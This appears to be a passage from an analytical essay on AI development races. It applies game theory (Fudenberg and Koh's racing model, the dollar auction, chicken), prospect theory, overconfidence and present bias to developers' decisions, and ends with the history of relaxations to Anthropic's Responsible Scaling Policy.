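With the numbers above and a hazard of 6 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium if the lag is no longer than about 3.9 years. At 5.1 per cent, just above the line, the lag can be at most four months. Above 8 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag. Hidden progress is therefore most harmful where pacing is only slightly better than racing. The first step of Amodei's plan, placing outside evaluators in each company, would shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of such an evaluator.

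They assume that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. In practice, developers use unreleased models for their own research, so a secret lead can become useful and dangerous much earlier.

### How far rivals go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each advance at a fixed speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, as if there were a tripwire at an unknown point ahead. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

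They prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the firms know each other to be rational, the technology never goes beyond a certain ceiling. This is the point at which a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop and never learned from being wrong. Such a firm overestimates its gains, because it expects every further step to win it market share. At the ceiling, even these overestimated gains are too small to justify the danger, so a firm left racing alone would stop too. Each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop as well, so neither goes further.

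Before the ceiling, a firm that stops first lets its rival keep going and take more of the market. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by about half each year. Technical progress enlarges the market by 30 per cent a year, and the firms divide it by a logistic contest function. With a decisiveness k of 1, a firm that is level with its rival raises its profit at a rate of 0.3 + k/2, or 80 per cent a year, if it advances while the rival stands still. The ceiling is where the hazard also reaches 80 per cent a year, after 3.5 years, when the accumulated chance of disaster is 78 per cent. If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop when the hazard reached 30 per cent a year, after one year and a total risk of 22 per cent, because neither gains share from progress that both make.

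In some equilibria, firms stop before they reach the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a lower bound, which is the point at which a monopolist would stop if its competitor had made no progress. In this example it comes after 1.9 years, at a total risk of 44 per cent, so in every equilibrium the firms go well past the point they would choose together. An observer might conclude that each firm keeps expecting the other to give up, although both understand the situation perfectly.

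If news of a stop takes time to arrive, each firm would rather its rival stopped first, and the firms may keep racing past the ceiling. When the news arrives quickly, a firm gains little by holding out, and the firms overshoot only slightly. If the delay is too long, racing forever can become an equilibrium.

### A rival that may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that neither firm is sure its rival is rational. Each thinks the other may be a "crazy" type, which never stops whatever the danger. In their numerical example, with time measured in years, racing brings disaster after one year on average. A firm's prospects are worth 10 years of current profit if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. If each firm were sure the other was rational, both would always stop eventually, provided a stop took less than 15 years on average to be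 noticed.

Suppose the average delay is two years and the firms have agreed to stop today. Each can keep the agreement, or continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational and keeps its word, stopping is worth 10 and waiting for proof 5.45, because the waiting firm goes on creating danger. If the rival is crazy, stopping is worth 0.74 and waiting 1.18. A firm that puts the probability of a rational rival at p keeps the agreement if

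p(10 − 5.45) ≥ (1 − p)(1.18 − 0.74),

which means that p must be at least 8.7 per cent.

Without an agreed date, one firm has to stop first and hope that the other follows. Stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and follows once it notices, and 0.74 if it is crazy. Racing forever is worth 1.18, so stopping first is better only if p, the probability that the rival is rational, is at least 17 per cent.

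If p is below 8.7 per cent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8.7 and 17 per cent, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium and race forever in another. Above 17 per cent, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely. Its probability is at most 24 per cent when p is 30 per cent, and at most 4 per cent when p is 50 per cent.

In the low-trust case, two rational firms can give up a payoff of 10 for one of 1.18 because each fears that the other is crazy. Suspicion of irrationality can therefore have the same effect as irrationality. The suspected rival may even be rational, since a cautious developer may be unable to tell a crazy type from a rival that puts the hazard close to zero or values winning very highly. Amodei's worry that China would break an agreement is a suspicion of this kind.

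Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because the rival will follow sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof, which tempts firms to break an agreement to stop together. The table gives the lowest p at which stopping first and stopping together are each worthwhile in the same example.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Stopping together | Stopping first |
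|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |

Two firms that each put p at 8.3 per cent can stop together if the delay is four years. If the delay is one or two years, waiting for proof is too tempting and stopping first is too risky, so they race until disaster. If it is six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 468* as showing that a slowdown needs both transparency and trust. His summary omits that, at some levels of trust, a partial improvement in transparency makes matters worse.

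That reversal depends on rather extreme numbers. Suppose racing carries a hazard of 20 per cent a year instead of 100, α is 15 per cent, and β and the discount rate are both 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that faster detection can rule out everything but endless racing only if the average detection delay is still above about four years. With a delay of six months, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival is at least 24 per cent likely to be rational. Distrust would therefore prevent a slowdown only if each firm were more than three-quarters sure that the other would never stop.

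### The dollar auction

People often compare arms races to the dollar auction, which Shubik (1971) introduced as a model of escalation in *The Dollar Auction game*. The highest bidder wins a dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Suppose one has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. Stopping costs the trailing bidder 95 cents, while winning with a bid of $1.05 would cost only 5 cents. The same reasoning then applies to the rival. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik's report that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". He thought the game was best played at a party where spirits are high and people calculate little.

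Rational bidders with limited money need not get into this position. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, found that if two players have $2.50 each and bid in steps of five cents, the first should open at 60 cents and the second should stay silent. To see why, start at the end:

1. Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50.
2. A player who has bid $1.55 would gain by jumping to $2.50, since this costs 95 cents more and wins a dollar. A rival with a lower bid would have to pay at least a dollar more to get there first, so it gives up.
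3. For the same reason, a player who has bid 60 cents would gain by jumping to $1.55, and a rival gains nothing by trying to stop this.

O'Neill concluded that the auction exploits some irrationality in the bidders and is "not innately a trap".

But the result depends on the spending limit. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) removed the limit in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* and found many equilibria. In some, one person bids five cents and nobody challenges. In others, two bidders keep outbidding each other, and whoever is behind bids again 90 per cent of the time. Retaking the lead costs that bidder 10 cents more and gives a 10 per cent chance that the rival stops and the bidder wins the dollar, so the bidder is indifferent between continuing and stopping. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) shows that it is not an equilibrium for both bidders to plan never to bid, because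 one of them would gain by bidding.

Bidding above a dollar is therefore weak evidence of irrationality. In an equilibrium where bidders continue 90 per cent of the time, bids go over a dollar in 14 per cent of auctions that open with bids of 5 and 10 cents. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation may come from a failure to coordinate on a peaceful equilibrium, but this cannot easily explain the totals at Shubik's parties. In the 90 per cent equilibrium, total payments exceed three dollars less than 5 per cent of the time, and average payments never exceed a dollar. If Shubik's totals were typical, his guests were making mistakes, perhaps the sunk cost fallacy.

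### Chicken

An AI race resembles the auction if each developer keeps adding a little risk to get ahead of the other. An important difference is that a developer can still decide not to take a risk it has planned, whereas a bidder has already committed the money.

Suppose a developer has cut so many corners that its system has a 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while the system of a rival slightly ahead of it has a 98 per cent chance. If the developer withdrew, the rival would no longer be under pressure and could reduce its risk to 1 per cent. If the developer's enmity is e, withdrawing is worth 0.99(1 − e) to it, while continuing is worth 0.01 even if it is certain to finish first. It should therefore withdraw if its enmity is below about 0.99. Even if the rival's risk stayed at 98 per cent, withdrawing would be better at any enmity below 0.5.

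This makes the race a game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. Each driver would rather swerve than crash, but wants the other to swerve. The table shows one developer's utility at an enmity of 0.5, assuming that the risk falls to 1 per cent if either yields and that developers who are level in the race are equally likely to finish first.

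| | Rival yields | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer yields | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Developer continues | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The game has two equilibria in which one developer yields and the other continues. In a third, each continues with a probability of 34 per cent, so both continue about 11 per cent of the time, almost certainly causing a catastrophe. This can happen even when both developers have consistent preferences and know that a rational rival would rather yield than have both continue.

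In chicken, seeming crazy is an advantage, because a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the same reputation leads rivals to keep racing, because a crazy firm goes on at full speed even if they stop. Stopping therefore sacrifices profit without making anyone safer. In the chicken example, by contrast, the remaining developer becomes careful, so yielding removes nearly all the danger.

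Whether a developer can safely give way therefore depends on whether competition was making its rival hurry. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports the hopeful view that it was, since in that model a credible commitment to caution can slow rivals down. If so, a reputation for restraint is more useful to a company than one for recklessness.

De-escalation is also harder if part of the risk is already permanent. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variation in which systems stay dangerous after development stops. A firm then compares the proportional gain in profit from further progress with the increase in the hazard divided by r + λ, where r is the discount rate and λ is the background hazard. Suppose another step would raise profit by 20 per cent and the annual hazard by 2 points, and the discount rate is 3 per cent. At a background hazard of 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.02/0.05,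 or 40 per cent, which exceeds the gain in profit, so the firm stops. At 17 per cent, the ratio is 0.02/0.20, or 10 per cent, and the firm continues. A firm that already faces a high hazard has less expected future profit to lose, which makes the race more like the dollar auction.

### Symmetry, known hazards and visible stopping

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two identical firms. Their ceiling also holds for more firms if everyone is known to be rational, but doubt grows with the number of rivals. A developer that thinks each of five rivals is 90 per cent likely to stop, independently of the others, should put the chance that all five stop at only 59 per cent. Differences between rivals also matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile state that is behind will cut corners if it is capable enough to win that way, and the shared risk falls if that state catches up.

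The firms in the model also know the hazard, whereas real developers disagree about it. With dividing lines at 5 and 8 per cent, a firm that estimates the hazard at 4 per cent wants to race and one that estimates it at 9 per cent wants to pace. To settle this disagreement, they would need shared evidence about the hazard, not better monitoring of each other's computers.

Stopping is difficult to observe, too. OpenAI did not publicly disclose its September suspension until 30 November. If its rivals learned of it only then, they could not have responded for about two months. *Racing to Ruin* treats news of a stop as conclusive and the stop as permanent, but a developer's statement about its own pause does not prove that the pause took place or guarantee that work will not resume. When firms can restart, Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling no longer holds. The threat of restarting can persuade firms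 to stop early, but it can also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

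## Losses, distorted probabilities and mistaken beliefs in individual decisions

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the suspicion that a rival is irrational can be enough to keep a race going. The people who run AI developers may themselves be irrational. Psychologists have found that people's choices under risk break the axioms of expected utility in predictable ways. People also misjudge their chances, but this need not make their preferences inconsistent.

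### The Allais choices

In Allais's best-known example, people choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Many take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of 500 million in the second.

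No utility curve fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, taking the certain sum means that

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100), or 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500).

Suppose people first choose between a certain 100 million and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Both options include an 89 per cent chance of 100 million. Replacing this with an 89 per cent chance of nothing produces a second choice, between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Independence requires the same preference in both choices, so people who take the certain sum in the first but prefer the chance of 500 million in the second violate it.

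Professionals also choose this way. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a version in which payments of up to $75,000 depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones share index, and 53 per cent of them violated independence.

People seem to care more about the difference between probabilities of 99 and 100 per cent than between 10 and 11 per cent. If a developer's leaders felt the same way, they would put great effort into making a nearly safe system completely safe, but would see less point in cutting a large risk by the same amount.

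### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), proposed an alternative to expected utility that allows for such choices. In their theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now but can also be what they expected or hoped for. They also give each outcome a weight that differs from its probability. In the 1992 version, a gain or loss of x has the value

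v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for a loss.

Because the exponent is below 1, a loss of 200 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 100. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, since it makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. If a gamble has only one outcome other than zero, its value is v(x) multiplied by the weight

w(p) = p^d/(p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d),

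where d is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If d were 1, the weights would equal the probabilities.

| Probability | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 13% | 19% | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Weight for a loss | 11% | 17% | 29% | 52% | 77% |

These are median estimates for 25 graduate students, who compared gambles over at most $400 with certain sums. The stakes are tiny compared with those of an AI race, but there is some evidence that the pattern is more general. Tversky and Kahneman cite a similar finding among experienced oil executives, who considered large but hypothetical sums. Levy's *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997) describes another experiment, in which students in China could earn three times their monthly income in one session. They still gave too much weight to small probabilities, although higher payments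 changed their willingness to take risks.

Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of liking or disliking risk. People who took more risks than others over unlikely gains, for instance, did not take noticeably more over likely losses. A founder's record of bold investments may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat a risk of catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which players' measured risk preferences did not explain their unsafe choices.

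### A developer that has fallen behind

Suppose a developer has lost its lead and compares its prospects with the position it used to hold. A careful plan would leave it 50 short of that position. A risky plan has a 60 per cent chance of leaving it 100 short and otherwise restores the old position. The risky plan loses 60 on average, so a developer that values each unit equally chooses the careful one. With the 1992 estimates, the values are:

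Careful plan: −2.25 × 50^0.88 = −70.4

Risky plan: 0.518 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) = −67.1

The developer now prefers the risky plan, but only because it treats a 60 per cent chance of the larger loss as if it were 52 per cent. With the true probability, the risky plan would be worth −77.7 and the developer would be careful. Loss aversion makes no difference here, because both plans involve only losses and the factor of 2.25 multiplies both values.

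The curve for losses makes the developer somewhat more willing to gamble. If each unit of loss counted equally, the developer would take the risky plan only when the chance of losing 100 was below 50 per cent. The curve raises this limit to 54 per cent, and the weighting of probabilities raises it further to 64 per cent.

Now suppose the developer has written off its old position and measures outcomes from the worst result. The careful plan becomes a certain gain of 50, worth 31.3, and the risky plan becomes a 40 per cent chance of gaining 100, worth 21.3. The developer now chooses the careful plan, although the final outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before. A choice that depends on the description of the options cannot come from consistent preferences over those outcomes.

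A prize for the winner can also lead a trailing developer to gamble, but that gamble is rational. The developer in this example, by contrast, gambles even though its payoff is proportional to its position.

### Weighing a catastrophe

Prospect theory often predicts caution rather than recklessness about the risks that AI leaders quote, because people give too much weight to chances of loss below about 38 per cent. A person who fits the 1992 estimates would treat a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe as if it were 17 per cent, and a 25 per cent risk as if it were 29 per cent.

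Take the game in which developers either build or pause, with a safe win as a gain of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of 9. At a risk of 5 per cent, building while the rival pauses is worth 0.5 to an expected-utility maximiser. For a developer that measures gains and losses from the paused world and has the 1992 estimates, building is worth

0.79 × 1 − 0.11 × 2.25 × 9^0.88 = −0.94,

so it pauses if its rival does. It still builds if its rival builds. These departures from expected utility therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and produce the conditional restraint that developers profess.

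The reference point also matters here. If the developer already counts victory as its own, a pause feels like losing 1 and a catastrophe like losing 10. It then builds at a risk of 5 per cent even if its rival pauses. At 10 per cent, it pauses if its rival does, whichever reference point it uses. With these payoffs and at the risks Amodei quotes, prospect theory makes developers at least as cautious as expected utility does, and sometimes more.

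However, Tversky and Kahneman's formula fits choices involving probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent, and they warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Levy adds that the usual attitudes to gains and losses may not hold for catastrophic losses.

The overweighting of small chances helps explain why outsiders enter a race. With the 1992 estimates, a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 billion is worth as much as a certain $10 billion, twice its expected value of $5 billion. The weighting also affects how people value safety work. Cutting a risk from 25 to 20 per cent prevents as many catastrophes as cutting it from 5 per cent to zero, but it lowers the weight people give the risk by about a third as much. A developer that cannot promise complete safety may therefore undervalue a large improvement.

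### Arms races and international conflict

Political scientists have used prospect theory to explain why states take large risks to defend what they have. Rose McDermott (1992) applied it to Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. McDermott argues that Carter saw himself as having lost ground compared with the situation before the hostages were taken, and so accepted a riskier plan than he otherwise would have.

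Levy hypothesizes that leaders take more risks to keep a position than to improve it, and more risks to recover a loss than its size justifies. He also hypothesizes that states find it easier to share gains than losses. If these hypotheses hold for AI, developers would find it easier to agree on limits to future capabilities than on giving up systems they already have.

Levy also reports that people adjust to gains almost immediately but to losses slowly, which could make a race worse each time the lead changes. Suppose one developer has 60 per cent of a market and its rival has 40, and the shares then swap. The overtaken developer still compares itself with its old share, so it sees a loss of 20 points to recover. The new leader has already adjusted to 60 per cent, so it would see a return to 40 as a loss. Both might gamble to avoid a loss, although their combined share has not changed.

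Applying the theory to a real conflict is difficult because nobody can observe a leader's reference point. Levy gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who refused to leave Kuwait after invading it in 1990. He may have come to see Kuwait as his own and gambled to avoid losing it. Or he may have kept the situation before the invasion as his reference point, found a return to it unacceptable, and judged the risk of war tolerable. Without independent evidence of how he saw the choice, either explanation fits, and a researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the behaviour can make the theory fit almost any decision.

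The same problem arises with AI. One can explain a laboratory's early release of a model as an attempt to recover a lost lead, or a delay as an attempt to protect its reputation. A convincing application would need evidence from before the decision, such as internal targets or board papers that show what the leaders regarded as normal. The experiments also concern individuals who know the odds, while a developer's choices involve many people and rivals who respond.

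### Overconfidence about winning

People can also take excessive risks because they overestimate their chances. *Overconfidence*, a textbook chapter, cites a study in which over 60 per cent of new US manufacturers had left their market within five years, and almost 80 per cent within ten. But when Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs, 81 per cent put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39 per cent gave businesses like theirs that good a chance.

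A small chance of great wealth can justify starting a business that will probably fail, so high failure rates alone don't prove overconfidence. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) therefore ran an experiment in which players decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If the market had room for four, nine entrants would break even as a group, and ten or more would lose money overall.

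In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on skill at puzzles or trivia. More players entered when it depended on skill, and this difference was much larger among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These players seem to have forgotten that their opponents had volunteered for the same reason. People who join a leading AI laboratory or start a new one also compete with others who chose the contest because they thought they were good at it.

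But overconfidence depends on the task. Don Moore and Daylian Cain (2007) found too many entrants when a quiz was easy and too few when it was hard, because players forgot that their rivals would find it hard too. Building superintelligence safely is hard, so the excess entry may not carry over to developers unless they think it is easy.

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008) classified chief executives of large US companies as overconfident if they kept stock options long after a cautious person with so much of their wealth in one company would have cashed them in. These executives had 65 per cent higher odds of making an acquisition than others. Their companies' shares fell by an average of 0.9 per cent when they announced a bid, compared with 0.12 per cent at other executives' companies. Holding options could also reflect inside knowledge or a taste for risk, but the fall in the share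 price suggests investors thought many of the deals unwise. Overconfidence also has benefits. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) found that companies run by overconfident chief executives obtained more heavily cited patents, so an industry built on difficult inventions may select such leaders.

Overconfidence about winning can make developers in a race unwilling to pause together. In the build-or-pause game, with a risk of 5 per cent and a payoff of −1 for losing to a safe rival, two equally matched developers each expect −0.45 if both build and 0 if both pause, so a joint pause would help both. If each believes it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing first, however, it expects 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 0.45, or 0.31, if both build, and so both reject the pause. They do the same whenever each believes its chance of finishing first is above about 74 per cent.

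At a risk of 20 per cent, however, even a developer that was certain to win would expect a payoff of −1 from building, so overconfidence about winning could not by itself make it prefer a race to a joint pause. It would also have to underestimate the risk.

### Optimism about one's own safety

A developer may also race because it overestimates how well its precautions work. Good evidence about its own system might change its mind, but more information about its rivals would not.

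Ordinary tendencies could produce such optimism. People underestimate how long their projects will take and how much will go wrong, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also note that people often prefer a bet in their own field to a game of chance with the same odds. An engineer might therefore rather rely on the laboratory's safety research than on a treaty, even if they thought both were equally likely to work.

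This optimism does not easily explain the leaders who quote double-digit risks and want everyone to pause, because a developer convinced that it was safe would want to continue alone. It better explains those who oppose any slowdown, or a founder who thought the risk was low when starting a company and became worried later.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous project can go ahead even if nobody is biased or selfish. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who want only what is best for everybody, and who can each start a project that affects everyone. Each agent independently estimates the project's value, is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it, and starts the project if the estimate is positive. Whether the project goes ahead therefore depends on the highest estimate, which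 tends to be too high.

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N agents thinks so is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N.

This is about 50 per cent for four agents, 58 per cent for five and 82 per cent for ten.

Rational agents can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other. Each should ask what the project is likely to be worth if everyone else has decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. If project values also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on one above 1. A developer that believes it can build superintelligence safely should likewise treat its rivals' doubts as evidence.

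The curse can also prevent a pause that needs everyone's consent. If a pause is worth 1 to the world and five developers judge it with errors drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one rejects it.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

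*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour conformity and that much progress has come from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. This is a good reason not to give everyone a veto over new ideas in general, but it is a weaker reason where a mistake could be irreversible.

The curse also fits the AI race only partly. Developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to make similar errors, and extra developers add less to the danger than they would if their errors were independent. Developers also gain from being first, while the agents in the model do not. The curse is most useful for explaining who starts a race. If a hundred people consider founding an AI company for the good of humanity, the ones who do will mostly be those who think the danger is small.

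### Why laboratories race, according to Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, describe a similar selection in their essay on If Anyone Builds It. They say that the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and they explain the behavior of those who did through a combination of psychological mechanisms.

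They argue that the leaders have become used to extreme risk. They compare AI with anaesthesia, where 1 to 10 patients in every 10,000 died in the 1950s and the rate hardly changed for over two decades. Anaesthetists thought this was low because they compared it with other medical risks. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards, and deaths fell about a hundredfold. In prospect theory's terms, the anaesthetists had taken the usual death rate as their reference point. AI researchers who regularly exchange double-digit estimates of the chance of doom may have done something similar.

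Yudkowsky and Soares also see scope neglect, in which people's concern hardly grows with the size of a harm. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Suppose a founder counts success as a gain of 1 and his own death as a loss of 9. He would then accept a risk of death of up to 10 per cent. If everyone else's death added another 90 to the loss, the limit would fall to 1 per cent. If scope neglect led him to add only 1, the limit would be about 9 per cent, so he would accept almost as high a risk of human extinction as of his own death alone.

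Valuing each extra life less than the one before need not violate the axioms. But Yudkowsky describes people who would be horrified by the destruction of one country and yet discuss human extinction calmly. Since extinction includes the destruction of that country, someone who regarded it as less terrible would be reacting to the description rather than the event. The wording of a probability can matter too. Levy points out that people judge a medical treatment differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent death rate. Amodei worded his own estimate both ways, first giving 10 to 25 per cent and then adding that this leaves a 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything goes fine.

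Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders do not feel the beliefs they state. A person can repeat a risk estimate in public, accept the argument for it in private, and still not expect to die. The stated risk is then the wrong number for an expected-utility calculation. Someone who says 20 per cent but acts as if the risk were 1 per cent may have consistent preferences. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because one can always choose a hidden probability that fits the behaviour. OpenAI's suspension of work on its strongest models and Anthropic's delays suggest that worry about the risks has at least some effect on what developers do.

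They are also sceptical of the argument that China will build superintelligence if American companies do not. They note that OpenAI's founders did not give this reason at the start, and say that anyone who believed it would at least suggest a treaty. That criticism was reasonable in 2025, but it applies less well to Amodei now that he has proposed international coordination that includes authoritarian governments.

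A few people in AI do not regard human extinction as a great loss, a view that may be alarming but isn't inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that incentives alone explain these decisions, giving the example of an OpenAI researcher who thinks that leaving would change nothing and that he may as well earn a large salary. They accept that incentives are part of the explanation, but not the largest part. They also concede that their psychological explanations may not all be necessary, since people have often done profitable, admired things that later harmed them.

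*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses incentives to explain why states neglect AI safety. If a state has capability m and its rival has capability n, its security is m − ψn, where ψ measures the rivalry. Suppose ψ is 1 and both states have a capability of 10, so each has a security of 0. If one state gives up 2 units to make its AI safer, its security falls to −2 and its rival's rises to 2. If both give up 2 units, each stays at 0, so neither loses security. Yet each state, acting alone, still cuts safety to the minimum. The formula does not include catastrophe, so it describes states that ignore the danger or treat it as too distant to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why people who talk about the danger would behave the same way.

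The build-or-pause game includes catastrophe and can explain why a worried developer keeps going, but it takes as given the value that players assign to a catastrophe. If leaders would accept a 10 per cent risk only because they are used to hearing such numbers, or because eight billion deaths feel much like one, then explaining their conduct by incentives first requires a psychological explanation of that value.

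## Preferences that change over time, and promises to slow down

Most plans for slowing AI development put the sacrifice in the future, when a model reaches some dangerous ability or a law takes effect. A developer that gives extra weight to the present can sincerely promise to slow down and then break the promise when the time comes, even if it fears a catastrophe as much as it did before. Economists can explain in the same way why people abandon their plans to make sacrifices later.

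### Present bias

Economic models usually assume exponential discounting, in which each year of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by the same factor, δ. A series of yearly utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, starting with this year's, is then worth

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

Exponential discounting multiplies a payoff's weight by the same factor, δ, for each period of delay. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz showed that if people weight payoffs only by how far away they are, this is the only pattern under which they never want to change an earlier plan. A low δ makes a person impatient but not inconsistent.

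In 1997 David Laibson used a slightly different formula to explain why people save less than they intend to:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

This is quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting. If β is below 1, the present gets extra weight relative to every future period, which economists call present bias.

Suppose slowing down costs a developer 10 in lost sales and brings a benefit of 15 a year later, in the form of safer systems. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1, so the developer has no ordinary impatience. From today's point of view:

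Slowing down this year: −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1

Slowing down next year: 0.6 × (−10 + 15) = 3

The developer carries on and sincerely promises to slow down next year. When next year comes, the loss is immediate, so slowing down is again worth −1, and the developer puts it off again even though it has learned nothing new. An exponential discounter would make the same choice for both years, slowing down if δ is above two-thirds and carrying on if it is below.

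Promises fail in this way only when the benefit is somewhat larger than the cost. With a cost of 10 and a β of 0.6, the benefit has to be between 10 and 16.7. The developer slows down at once if the benefit is above that range, and never wants to slow down if it is below. If β is 0.9, the range shrinks to between 10 and 11.1. Present bias therefore better explains why a developer puts off a useful security upgrade than why it ignores a danger that it thinks far outweighs the cost of stopping.

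A developer that doesn't realize its preferences will change keeps promising to slow down and breaking the promise. One that does realize it would want to make its promise binding. In the example, it would give up as much as 3 today for a rule that forced it to slow down next year. The rule would need only a small penalty, because any immediate penalty above 1 would make slowing down the better choice when the time came.

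### How developers' commitments changed

The best-known promise of later restraint is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) first published on 19 September. It sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they were and set out safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever the safeguards for the next level were not ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

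According to a footnote in the policy, even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. But in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of later changes. The main ones that relaxed a requirement are:

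| Version and date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests for dangerous abilities at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels |
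| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | The few employees who could do this add little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to meet the strictest standards alone | The risk depends on every developer |

Other changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help governments develop weapons, and version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, to demand external reviews.

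By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. The company would admit that it had done so and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. In the July 2026 version, it commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, for as long as it keeps that lead, or if all its close competitors can show that their models are safe and it has not yet matched them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

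Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company could hardly meet the highest standards by itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

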